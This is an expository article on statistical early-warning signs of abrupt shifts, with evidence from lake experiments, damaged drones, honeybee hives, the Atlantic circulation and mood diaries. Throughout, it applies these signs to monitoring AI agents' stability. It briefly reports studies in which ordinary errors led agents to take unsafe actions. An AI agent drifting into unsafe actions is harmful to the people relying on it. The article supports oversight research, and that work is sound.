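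Copying makes such a test more precise. Suppose the operator saves the simple system early in the run, when a = 0.5, and again later, when a = 0.7. At each point, the operator pushes 15 copies by 5 units and leaves 15 alone. After two steps, 1.25 units of the push remain at the early point and 2.45 at the late one, and the difference between these amounts has a z of about 2. Running 60 copies for two steps takes 120 agent steps, about half as many as two windows of 121. The test needs fewer steps because the operator knows when the push came and how large it was. However, 5 units is more than four times the early standard deviation, and the theory covers only small disturbances. A smaller push would require more copies.

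Disturbing copies is also safer than disturbing the live agent. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, ordinary errors often led to unsafe behavior, so a disturbance that looks harmless may cause the shift the operator wants to prevent. A false error would also stay in the live agent's context.

Both measurements are best treated as proposed ways to warn of shifts in agents, although researchers have tried parts of them. Jha and colleagues inserted errors into agents' work, but they counted unsafe actions and did not measure how long recovery took. *Beyond pass@1* repeated each task three times, but always from the beginning, so its results don't show how far copies started from the same point in the middle of a run would spread apart.

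## Where the indicators have given usable warning

The best evidence that rising variance and autocorrelation can serve as warnings comes from laboratory cultures, experimental lakes and drones. In most of these tests, the researchers caused the decline themselves, measured often and had an undisturbed system for comparison.

### Laboratory populations

Boettiger and colleagues describe three experiments in which biologists pushed small populations toward collapse. In one, Dai and colleagues used yeast that dies out if it becomes too sparse. In the picture of the ball and the valley, the density below which the yeast dies out is the ridge, and the density at which it normally settles is the valley floor. Variance and autocorrelation rose near the point where the two densities meet. In another experiment, Veraart and colleagues used cyanobacteria, which grow less in strong light. Recovery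 slowed near the transition, and autocorrelation rose. Boettiger and colleagues count these two experiments among the best demonstrations of a fold in living systems, but add that reliable detection requires enough measurements, replicate populations and controls.

Drake and Griffen reduced the food of water fleas until the population could no longer replace itself. Variability, skewness and autocorrelation all rose before the animals died out. But the stable population size in this case shrinks smoothly to zero, without a jump, so counting the water fleas would probably have revealed the danger too. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that the indicators add anything.

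### A lake with more predators

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the indicators on a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a species that eats small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake contained about 1,280 young bass. A year later, its small fish, zooplankton and algae had become similar to those of a neighboring lake that bass already dominated, which the researchers had left alone as a reference.

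Each day the researchers computed the indicators from the previous 28 daily measurements of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae. In the manipulated lake, autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. A rise almost to 1 is large enough to show up even in a window of only 28 values. Because the reference lake had the same weather, the researchers could rule out a hot or stormy summer as the cause.

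Carpenter and colleagues report that the warning came more than a year before the shift was complete. But the shift had started much earlier. When autocorrelation approached 1 in 2009, the lake already held 27 of the 42 added bass, and its food web was changing. Relative to the start of the shift, the warning was closer to early detection than to a forecast. It would still be useful to a lake manager, because the change took more than a year, but much less useful for an agent that changes within four steps.

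The researchers also call their conditions ideal, because they changed the lake slowly compared with how fast the algae respond and sampled both lakes often and in the same way.

### Stopping an algal bloom

In a later experiment, researchers acted on the warning. They used Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan, which were one lake until an earthen dike divided them. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) reports that the team added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day from June 1, 2015, to cause an algal bloom. The team left Paul Lake unfertilized and added nutrients to a third lake throughout.

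The team stopped fertilizing Peter Lake on June 29, when the indicators crossed limits it had set in advance. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports that algal pigments, oxygen saturation and pH then fell rapidly to levels similar to those in the unfertilized lake, while a large bloom formed in the third lake. Michael Pace, who led the study, said in a University of Virginia account that the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

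This is the clearest case of people using the indicators to avert a shift, but it covers one lake in one summer, and a bloom in a different lake can't prove that Peter Lake would have had one as large. The researchers also knew what was driving the change and could stop it in a day. If the nutrients had come from surrounding farms, two weeks might not have been enough to stop them. According to the paper, it is safer to keep nutrients low in the first place.

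Further experiments gave mixed results. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* covers six fertilizations, five of which led to blooms. At least one indicator gave advance warning of each bloom, but the lead time ranged from 1 to 57 days. The researchers tracked standard deviation and autocorrelation in both algal pigments and oxygen, and tracking more series makes it more likely that one will rise early by chance. In *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, standard deviation rose before a bloom in most of the measured variables, but autocorrelation gave little or no warning, even though its rise had been a reason to stop the fertilizer in the 2015 trial. So it is hard to know in advance which indicator to trust, even in similar lakes given the same kind of push.

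### Damaged drones

A drone resembles an AI agent more than a lake does, because the drone senses the results of its actions and corrects its course. A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers, and software called a controller constantly adjusts their speeds to keep it level. The controller also compensates for damage, so a damaged drone can seem to fly normally until it suddenly goes out of control.

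In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) in Delft and Wageningen tested whether autocorrelation reveals such hidden damage. They cut 10% or 15% off the tip of one drone propeller blade at a time. With 30% removed, their main drone could not fly stably, and with 15% removed, it sometimes lost control during demanding maneuvers, shooting upward with its rotors oscillating wildly. They analyzed 247 flights of about a minute each, none of which ended in a crash.

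The researchers measured the speed of each rotor, which reflects both the controller's commands and the drone's response. From this signal of 500 values per second, they subtracted a three-value moving average, then computed lag-1 autocorrelation over windows of 300 values, or 0.6 seconds. They chose this window so that healthy flights would have an autocorrelation of about 0.5, which leaves room for a rise. To compare flights, they took the median for each rotor over the whole flight.

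The probability that a random median from a damaged flight exceeded one from a healthy flight was 0.59 with 10% damage and 0.76 with 15%. These figures can be read like an AUC, where 0.5 is chance, but they compare damaged drones with healthy ones, not flights that lost control with flights that didn't, so they don't measure lead time. The comparison also treats the four rotors of one flight as independent, although they share the same maneuvers and wind, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

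The typical rise at 15% damage was only 0.027. A single window of 300 values has a standard error of about 0.05, so one window could not reveal such a rise. It was detectable because a one-minute flight supplies about 30,000 values. If an agent produces one value per step, the two-window comparison would need about 7,800 steps in each window for a rise from 0.5 to 0.527 to reach significance.

Autocorrelation also revealed weaknesses that the researchers had not created. At 15% damage, it was 0.76 overall, but 0.83 when the damage was to the rear rotors and 0.70 when it was to the front ones, probably because the battery sits at the back and the rear rotors have to work harder. Wind raised autocorrelation even without damage, so the researchers could hardly tell moderate damage from a gust, though 15% damage still stood out.

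A similar drone with different control software could hover with up to 55% of a blade missing, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage. The damage a drone can tolerate therefore depends on its controller as well as its propeller. Van Beers and colleagues point out that the indicator shows stability worsening relative to normal flight, but not how much more damage the drone can take before it loses control, or what is causing the problem.

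### A falling pendulum

*Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the indicator closer to failure by simulating a pole balanced upright on a cart. A controller pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole from falling. The researchers strengthened gravity's pull on a tilted pole in steps and ran 100 simulations at each step.

| Pull toward falling (normal = 1) | Median lag-1 autocorrelation | Average tilt (radians) | Runs in which the pole fell |
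|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.002 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 3 | – | 0.544 | 98% |

Median autocorrelation rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and at the next level the pole fell in nearly every run, after 4.4 seconds on average. An operator who waited for a value near 1 would have had no warning. Autocorrelation was most useful at a pull of 2, where it had already risen but the pole stood as straight as before. At 2.5, the average tilt had roughly quadrupled, so a simple check of the tilt would also have given a warning.

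A second experiment used a lighter cart, which made the pole move faster and harder for the controller to balance. Median autocorrelation rose from 0.70 at 3 kilograms to 0.79 at 0.2 kilograms, where one run in a hundred failed. At 0.1 kilograms, every run failed. Without measurement noise in the simulation, the 0.1-kilogram cart stayed balanced, so the upright state still existed and noise had pushed the system out of it. Autocorrelation can therefore give warning of a noise-induced shift if the system first becomes gradually easier to knock over.

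### Choosing the signal and the window

The pendulum study also gives rules for setting up the indicator in a system with a controller. For the signal, it recommends the controller's commands or the response of the motors that carry them out, because instability usually appears there. The next step is to remove slow, normal corrections by subtracting a moving average. If measurements arrive F_s times per second and normal corrections occur at frequencies below F_m, the average should cover at most

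D = F_s/(4F_m)

values. The window for computing autocorrelation should then contain at least 8D values. For the pendulum, with 100 measurements per second and F_m = 6.25, D is 4 and the window is 32 values long. If F_m is unclear, van Beers and colleagues suggest choosing D so that the remaining signal behaves like the simple series in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus noise. Longer windows are better at showing lasting changes, and shorter ones at showing brief excursions.

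Copying these rules for an agent is risky. Suppose a coding agent reads, edits and tests in cycles of 12 steps. With one value per step, F_m is 1/12, so D is 3 and the window is at least 24 steps long. In the invented coding run, the sign of trouble is that recoveries grow from one or two steps to between six and nine. A three-step moving average would adjust to such a long detour within a few steps, so subtracting the average would remove most of the detour. The rules suit instabilities faster than the controller's normal corrections, and van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that slower ones are harder to see this way. An agent's decline may well be slower than its normal cycle.

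Whether an indicator gives warning can also depend on how demanding the task is. The researchers flew a real drone with one rotor at full thrust, and with that rotor's thrust reduced by 14.6% and by 21.5%. While the drone hovered, autocorrelation was clearly higher only at 21.5%, so monitoring hovering alone would have missed the smaller fault. In a figure-eight flight, autocorrelation was already higher at 14.6%, though the drone still followed its path well. At 21.5%, three of the five figure-eight flights ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly shot upward.

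### Alarms within a single flight

*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an alarm comes in time, which comparing damage levels doesn't show. It uses recordings of 91 flights in which drones lost control. In 83 of them, a very fast spin caused growing wobbles, and loss of control was defined as a tilt of more than 90 degrees. In the other eight, the drones shot upward.

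Their monitor compares recent autocorrelation values with those from normal flight and those expected near loss of control. It makes this comparison over windows of different lengths, such as the latest 150, 500 and 750 values. As control worsens, high values fill the shortest window first, so that window's detector raises the first alarm. If the 500-value detector has raised an alarm, the 750-value detector should follow about 250 values, or half a second, later. The monitor forecasts loss of control at that moment, or sooner if the earlier alarms followed each other faster than expected.

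| Drone | Flights that lost control | Correct alarms | Normal flights | False alarms in normal flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | 49 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| CineGo | 34 | 34 | 11 | 2 |
| SuperKnight5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DamselFly | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The forecasts reached 0.9 seconds ahead and averaged about 0.44 seconds for the DataCan75. The best of four neural networks, which had trained on recordings of that drone losing control, gave 43 correct alarms. In the other six flights it raised the alarm before the dangerous spin began, which the new monitor did once. It also gave false alarms in four of the six normal flights, though the networks gave longer lead times than the new monitor.

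The researchers also tried the monitor on the CineGo without any data on loss of control, assuming instead that autocorrelation would lie between 0.9 and 1. The numbers of correct and false alarms stayed the same, and the alarms came only slightly later. This is encouraging for monitoring agents, because operators usually have many more records of normal runs than of any particular failure.

The SuperKnight5 and DamselFly are a harder test because the researchers had tuned the monitor on the CineGo. It caught all eight losses of control, but its predicted times were off by about three seconds on average for the SuperKnight5 and 0.7 seconds for the DamselFly. The researchers also had to give it data from normal flights of each new drone, and they changed the window lengths for the DamselFly.

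These alarms forecast the 90-degree tilt, but many came after the instability had begun, when the drone was already wobbling. For the CineGo, the average tilt at the alarm was just under 40 degrees, although this drone also exceeded 70 degrees in normal aggressive flight.

van Beers and colleagues exclude collisions and sudden, severe faults, because the drone doesn't approach these gradually. The pendulum study likewise expects no slowing down before an instantaneous failure.

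### What an agent operator could arrange

**A reference system** is the easiest of these conditions to provide. An operator can run a second copy of the agent at the same time, with the same tools and a similar task, which gives a closer match than ecologists usually find. If an outside service becomes slow, both copies will take longer to recover from failed commands, just as a storm affects both lakes.

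**A known, slow push** is easy to arrange in a test. As in the drone study, the operator could compare fixed levels, such as runs that start with the context 20%, 50% or 80% full. Forty runs of 50 steps at each level would provide 2,000 steps, enough for a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to about 0.55 to be statistically significant. The result wouldn't warn of a shift in any one run, but it could justify a limit on how full the context may get. The same test could show whether a change to the harness makes the agent more or less stable, a use that van Beers and colleagues propose for machines in general. In everyday use, several conditions change at once, and the operator may not know which one matters. That makes it hard to intervene as the lake researchers did when they stopped adding fertilizer.

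**A clear stable state** requires a task with a steady level of normal performance. An agent that answers a constant stream of similar support tickets comes closer to the steady state of hovering than one that builds an application from start to finish. For an agent that builds applications, the operator could disturb saved copies while they work on a standard exercise, such as fixing a small bug. The figure-eight flights suggest this exercise should be fairly difficult, because an easy one may hide the decline.

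**Fast sampling** is the hardest condition to meet. Recording every token produces more data but doesn't give the agent more chances to recover from a mistake. The average lead time of 0.44 seconds for the DataCan75 corresponds to 220 recorded values, which is more than the number of steps in the invented coding run.

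## Missed shifts and false alarms in ecology and climate

Outside experiments, researchers usually can't sample as often as they would like, slow the change down or compare the system with an undisturbed control. In records of beehives, lakes and ocean currents, the indicators have often missed shifts and raised false alarms. These failures have different causes and need different remedies.

### Honeybee colonies

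In their November 2026 study of honeybees, Proverbio and colleagues checked each step from theory to useful warning. They found that the health of a single bee could in theory shift abruptly, but measuring it reliably means killing the bee. They then studied three mathematical models of a whole colony. In the simplest, bees work in the hive and later fly out as foragers, and the control parameter is the foragers' death rate. As the death rate rises, the colony recovers more slowly from disturbances in all three models, so a warning is plausible. But the colony shrinks smoothly to zero instead of dropping suddenly, as the water fleas did in Drake and Griffen's experiment, so its size is itself a warning. By the simplest model's equations, raising the foragers' daily death rate from 0.25 to 0.35 shrinks a stable colony from about 7,400 bees to about 260.

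**Short records.** Proverbio and colleagues then simulated the simplest model at ten death rates in this range and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. With one year of data per death rate, neither showed a lasting significant rise, whether measurements were taken ten times a day or months apart. With 10,000 days (27 years) per rate, both did. The trends became significant at about 1,600 days per rate, provided measurements were less than 100 days apart. Across all ten rates, that is about 44 years of data, while mites can destroy a real colony in one or two years.

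Frequent sampling can't make up for a short record, but researchers can test whether a record is too short. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* fits two models to the same data, one with constant stability and one in which stability declines steadily toward a fold. It then simulates 500 series from each fitted model and refits both models to every series. The results show how often a given alarm threshold would cause false alarms or miss a real decline. If the two sets of simulations look much alike, researchers can't tell from the record whether stability is declining.

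Proverbio and colleagues also analyzed ten real hives in northern Italy. In 2018, beekeepers treated five of them against mites and left the other five infested. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the infested ones collapsed. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. For each indicator, the researchers used Kendall's tau up to the current date as the warning score, and they repeated the analysis with daily averages.

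| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the healthy ones. Only mean temperature did better than chance in both versions of the data, but with five hives in each group, an AUC of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.18. At the best threshold for mean temperature, the daily data gave a lasting alarm in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived, and the 20-minute data gave one in all ten.

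Proverbio and colleagues argue that an imperfect alert could still be worth having if it comes a month early and lets a beekeeper take preventive action. This is true only if the action is cheap enough to take for every hive. Also, only infested colonies collapsed in the study, so the warning signs may have been signs of mites rather than of collapse.

**The wrong variable.** Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, so its temperature is a poor indicator of how many bees are left. Between August and October, the temperature stayed level in several hives while their colonies shrank. Later in the fall, it dropped in some hives whose colonies were stable or growing. The drone researchers avoided this problem by measuring the work needed to keep the drone level rather than measuring its tilt. The equivalent for a hive would be the bees' heating effort, which a thermometer doesn't measure.

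Recording more variables helps only if the analysis picks the right one. Principal component analysis, a common method, picks the combination of variables that fluctuates most. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, applied the indicators to a simulated plankton population approaching collapse. Principal component analysis would have picked the predators, although only their prey was recovering more and more slowly. Morr and colleagues instead estimated the recovery of both populations together and detected the slowdown, but they used 5,000 measurements per window.

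### Testing only systems that collapsed

The honeybee study would have looked like a success if it had left out the surviving colonies. Many tests of warning indicators include only systems that collapsed, because researchers look for data on famous collapses.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* compares testing an indicator only on systems that collapsed to a mistake made in court. Suppose one innocent person in a million would match the DNA from a crime scene. A prosecutor who concludes that a matching defendant has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent has confused the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In a country of 100 million people, about a hundred innocent people would match. Similarly, the share of collapses that follow a rising indicator differs from the share of rising indicators that precede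 a collapse. An operator needs the second share to interpret an alarm, and estimating it requires data that include systems that did not collapse.

Studying only systems that collapsed can even create a rise in the indicators. In simulations by Boettiger and Hastings, the indicators often rose before collapses caused purely by chance, although the system had not become any less stable. In real time, this rise appears only during the random swing that causes the collapse, but a historical study would count it as a successful warning.

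As a partial defense, Boettiger and Hastings point out that an excursion that is fast for the system need not be fast for the people managing it. They might have years to respond in a forest that changes over centuries, but a few steps in the case of an agent.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing records before knowing how they end, or by including comparable records without a collapse. Agent operators can do this more easily than ecologists because they can keep the logs of all runs, not just the disastrous ones.

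### Collapses that trigger other collapses

A system can also tip because another system has tipped. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues simulated a slow upstream system that sets the conditions for a downstream system 20 times as fast. They estimated the downstream system's recovery rate from recent data, extrapolated the trend, and predicted a shift if the extrapolated stability was low enough.

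When the upstream system's influence changed steadily with its state, the method still had some skill at forecasting the downstream shift, though less than for the upstream one. When the upstream system affected the downstream one only while tipping, the forecasts were no better than random until the upstream tipping began. Until then, the downstream system stays just as stable, so there is no slowing to measure. It then approaches its own bifurcation entirely during the upstream collapse, so the warning can't last longer than that collapse.

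Ashwin and colleagues give Greenland's ice sheet and the Atlantic currents as a possible case. Meltwater would flow into the ocean fastest while the ice sheet was collapsing, so measurements of the currents might reveal little beforehand.

In such cases it makes sense to monitor the upstream system, whose shift Ashwin and colleagues could predict over short periods. For instance, if a coding agent works from another agent's plan, the coding agent's recovery times may look normal until the planning agent fails, so an operator would need to monitor both.

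Collapses can also spread between neighbors. Boettiger and colleagues describe models of dry landscapes in which one patch loses its vegetation and the loss spreads to other patches that are still far from their own tipping points. The landscape as a whole does not become slower to recover from disturbances beforehand.

### Changes that imitate slowing down

False alarms often arise because something other than recovery has changed. The table shows how three changes affect the earlier series, in which half of each deviation remains after one step and the random pushes have a variance of 1.

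| What changes | Share of a deviation left after one step | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| The system recovers more slowly | 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| The pushes become correlated | 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| A slowly changing neighbor gains influence | 0.5 | 4.85 | 0.84 |

Only the second row shows critical slowing down, but both indicators rise in all three cases, so requiring a rise in both doesn't prevent these false alarms.

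**Correlated noise.** In the third row, the pushes are as strong as before, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, as when one cold day follows another. Proverbio and colleagues found strongly correlated noise in the hives. Slow fluctuations already dominated nearly all the temperature records before the fall decline. An indicator that rises as fluctuations slow therefore had little room to increase, and its AUC was 0.50.

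One correction is to fit a model in which both the system's deviations and the disturbances that cause them partly carry over from one step to the next. However, a system that keeps 0.5 of each deviation, with disturbances correlated at 0.8, produces the same pattern of correlations as a system that keeps 0.8, with disturbances correlated at 0.5. Researchers can't tell from a single series whether the system or the disturbances change more slowly, so they have to assume an answer or measure the disturbances separately. An agent's log records some of the disturbances, such as failed commands and slow tool responses, so an operator can check whether these have started to come in clusters.

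**A change in noise strength** can hide a real loss of stability as well as imitate one. In one simulation of a system approaching a fold, Morr and colleagues reduced the noise strength from 0.2 to 0.06. By the formula for variance, this reduction would lower the variance by more than half even if recovery became five times slower, so anyone who waited for variance and autocorrelation to rise together would miss the shift.

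Morr and colleagues separate the system's recovery from the noise by looking at how the system moves from each position. The average movement shows how strongly the system returns to its stable state, and the spread of the movements shows how strong the noise is. In their simulation, the method detected that recovery was slowing even though the variance was falling. It required 1,000 measurements per window, and it assumes that the noise is uncorrelated.

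**Drifting interactions.** In the last row of the table, a neighboring system with a variance of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9 gradually gains influence over the series. The series picks up the neighbor's slow movements, although both systems still recover as quickly as before. Something similar could happen to an agent that relies more and more on an outside service with long busy periods. If data from both systems are available, an analysis like Morr and colleagues' can estimate the systems' recovery separately from their influence on each other.

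**Changing measurements.** In the 20-minute hive data, some abrupt changes in variance and autocorrelation coincided with work on the sensors in late September. A better instrument can also change these indicators. Random measurement error as large as the true fluctuations halves the measured autocorrelation, for example from 0.5 to 0.25, so switching to a perfect instrument would double it without any change in the system. The variance would fall in this case, so requiring both indicators to rise would help avoid a false alarm. Filling gaps by interpolation also adds artificial autocorrelation, according to *Quantifying Limits*. For an agent, a new logging format or an updated harness can affect the indicators as a new sensor would, so it is safest to compute them separately before and after such a change.

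### Smooth changes, and nine lakes

A system can become slower to recover from disturbances without ever shifting suddenly. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Kéfi and colleagues in which more grazing gradually reduces a population, with no tipping point. Variance and autocorrelation rise to a rounded peak and then fall, whereas near a fold they would rise to a sharp peak. While they are still rising, an observer may be unable to tell the two cases apart. An alarm in this situation would be only partly false, because the population does take longer to recover even though it does not suddenly collapse.

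Such ambiguous changes may be common in nature. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes, treating algae and small animals separately. They classified a change as a critical transition, meaning a shift through a fold, only if plankton numbers jumped both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients, and had two distinct levels. They also looked for signs that the plankton followed a different path when the change reversed. Only four of the 18 cases qualified, and no lake had a critical transition in both groups. Someone who monitors only one group may therefore miss a transition in the other.

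O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the indicators could distinguish between 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. For each method, they removed trends and seasonal patterns in whichever way worked best on the transitioning lakes, so the hit rates are a best case.

| Method | Correct, monthly data | Correct, yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, all data so far | 59% (38–77%) | 71% (47–87%) |
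| One series, all data so far | 57% (37–75%) | 67% (45–84%) |
| One series, rolling window | Near 50% | 29% (14–51%) |
| EWSNet, a trained neural network | About 41% | About 41% |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% credible intervals, and all of them include 50%. Always answering "no critical transition" would have been right for 85% of the series. In monthly data, the best single indicator, which combined several series, detected 62% of the transitions but correctly classified only 49% of the cases without one. One version of EWSNet detected 92% of the transitions but also raised an alarm in 80% of the cases without one. Another version, which rescaled the data first, detected only 12% of the transitions.

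An earlier study of five freshwater ecosystems (Gsell 2016) had slightly more favorable results. Some indicators rose several years before a known shift, but different indicators seldom agreed, and choosing the right variable required knowing what was driving the ecosystem.

Defenders of the indicators can reply that O'Brien and colleagues, as they acknowledge, applied them to every kind of plankton without knowing which would slow down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes think the theory should work best in shallow lakes. They cite a sediment record in which Wang and colleagues found flickering between clear and murky water years before a lake turned murky for good. But that lake was already known to have shifted, so the record can't show how often flickering occurs without a lasting shift. O'Brien and colleagues recommend estimating stability directly from the way many species change together,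 which doesn't require assuming that a fold lies ahead. A more modest goal for agents, too, would be to measure whether an agent is becoming less stable without claiming to know what comes next.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The dispute over the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) shows most clearly the difference between a system that is less stable and one that is about to tip. The AMOC is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. According to Carbon Brief, a simple model from 1961 suggested that such a circulation could have two stable states. Enough fresh water could push it into a weaker state, and restoring the original conditions would not be enough to bring it back.

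In 2021, Niklas Boers examined eight indices of the circulation based on ocean measurements and found signs that it had become less stable, according to a summary by Skeptical Science. In 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen predicted that it would collapse around the middle of this century. Ashwin and colleagues explain that the date comes from extrapolating the recovery rate. In the fold equation, the recovery rate is 2√m, so its square is 4m. If m falls at a steady speed, the squared recovery rate falls in a straight line, and the tipping point is where the line reaches zero.

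Small errors in such a calculation can move the predicted date by decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the squared recovery rate was 1 in 1920 and 0.5 in 2020. A straight line through these points reaches zero in 2120. If the 2020 value was really 0.4, the line reaches zero in 2087, and if it was 0.6, in 2170. Errors of this size hardly affect the conclusion that the system has become less stable.

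Ben Yami (2024) argued that the uncertainties are too large to predict such dates. The uncertainties come from assumptions about how the circulation works and how conditions will change, from the shortage of direct observations, and from gaps in the older records that substitute for them. According to Inverse's *Point Of No Return*, the researchers concluded that the time cannot be estimated accurately. This criticism is about the date and does not settle whether the circulation has lost stability.

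Better data would not prevent every false alarm or late warning. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a system whose conditions worsened almost to the tipping point and then improved. The method correctly found that stability was declining but predicted a shift that never happened. In another simulation, a different part of the system determined the measured recovery rate, which showed no clear trend until shortly before the tipping point.

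The debate in 2026 has centered on climate models. climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026) discusses a new study that projects the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) will weaken by 51% on average by 2100. Some reports also mentioned a 50% chance of a shutdown, but that figure is an expert's judgment based on several studies, not a result of the new one. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf said in Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* that a circulation this weak would very likely be on its way to shutting down. In simulations that continue beyond 2100, most models with a 50% decline by that year eventually shut down, some only by 2300 or 2500. Other experts told Live Science that the estimates depend heavily on which variables go into the analysis.

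Concern about a shutdown has therefore grown since 2023, but there is still no reliable date for one. Zhang (2026) adds that persistent random disturbances could tip the circulation even if outside conditions stayed the same, and that those conditions are now changing quickly compared with the circulation's own pace. Either factor would undermine a date extrapolated from a slow decline. Similarly, an operator who saw an agent recovering more and more slowly would have reason to make a backup or restrict permissions, but no sound basis for predicting the step at which it will fail.

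## Tests on human mood, study habits and conversation

Mood diaries, homework and online discussions are more like an agent's log than a lake's chlorophyll record is, because entries arrive at irregular intervals, outside events keep interfering, and researchers have to turn words or ratings into numbers. The longest line of research is on depression.

### One patient's diary

Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning*, proposed that mood can have alternative stable states with tipping points between them. If so, moods should take longer to fade as a person nears depression or recovery. Among 535 people in the general population and 93 depressed patients, those whose symptoms were about to change already had higher variance and autocorrelation in their emotions. However, a warning requires a rise within one person, and this evidence compares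 different people at one time, some of whom are always moodier than others.

*Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression* (Wichers and Groot, 2016) reported that autocorrelation and variance rose in a 57-year-old man's mood ratings before his depressive symptoms jumped. He had been depressed several times and was coming off an antidepressant. Up to ten times a day he rated feelings such as "cheerful" and "restless" on a seven-point scale, which produced 1,474 reports in 239 days. His dose fell to zero over eight weeks, and neither he nor the researchers knew in advance when the reduction would begin. His symptoms jumped around day 127, about four weeks after the last dose.

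The conditions were unusually good because the researchers knew what was changing, it changed slowly, and each 30-day window contained about 185 reports, nearly as many as the invented coding run has steps. But the study followed only one patient, who relapsed, so it can't show how often the indicators rise in patients who don't. Coming off the drug may also have made his mood more variable by itself. *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* adds that the original researchers judged the rise in autocorrelation from a graph, without a significance test.

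Wichers's follow-up study of six people, *Early warning signals based on momentary affect dynamics*, again found that the indicators rose a month before a shift in symptoms. But only one of the six clearly had such a shift, and the indicators also rose in one of the four who clearly had none.

### Groups of patients

Later studies followed larger groups for months and included people whose symptoms never changed suddenly. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviews these studies. The table covers four studies that used rolling windows, and its ranges reflect different settings, such as the window length.

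| Group | Cases with / without a shift | Autocorrelation rose before a shift | Autocorrelation rose without a shift | Standard deviation rose before a shift | Standard deviation rose without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults at risk | 26 / 71 | 24–30% | 24–30% | 30–38% | 33–40% |
| Adults with bipolar disorder | 15 / 9 | 25–36% | 16–25% | 15–38% | 28–33% |
| Adults in remission from depression | 19 / 18 | 37–42% | 6–22% | 26–37% | 6–11% |
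| Adults starting treatment for depression | 9 / 32 | 44% | 27% | 11% | 12% |

Among the young adults, autocorrelation rose as often in those who stayed stable as in those who got worse, so an alarm based on it would not have helped predict who got worse. The indicators did best among the adults in remission, who were coming off antidepressants, but still missed most relapses, even with an average of 524 reports per person. According to *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, variance rose significantly more in people who relapsed than in people who didn't, but autocorrelation did not.

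In the treatment group, a shift meant a sudden improvement. *Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals in Individuals Receiving Treatment* reports that autocorrelation rose in at least one emotion measure for 89% of the people who improved suddenly and 62.5% of those who didn't. An alarm based on a rise in any measure would therefore have been right for 8 people and wrong for 20. Of the people with an alarm, 29% improved suddenly, compared with 22% of all participants.

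These figures may even be too favorable. Helmich and colleagues point out that every study first identified the shifts and then looked for a rise before them. In practice, a monitor would have to test repeatedly, whether or not a shift was coming, and each test could raise a false alarm. If the tests were weekly and independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 58% of stable people would get at least one within 17 weeks. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more shifts.

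As with the lakes, many of these shifts may not have involved a fold, or the researchers may have tracked the wrong variables. People may also recover from a bad moment too quickly for a few reports a day to capture, and in long studies some participants use a narrower part of the rating scale over time, which lowers the variance. Dablander and colleagues (2022) found in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals* that the indicators depend strongly on the details of the system and are very sensitive to noise. But Helmich and colleagues object that researchers can use such explanations to excuse any missed shift, which makes the theory nearly impossible to refute. They suggest first looking for independent signs of a fold, such as two distinct stable states, or a return to health that requires better conditions than those in which the person became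 ill.

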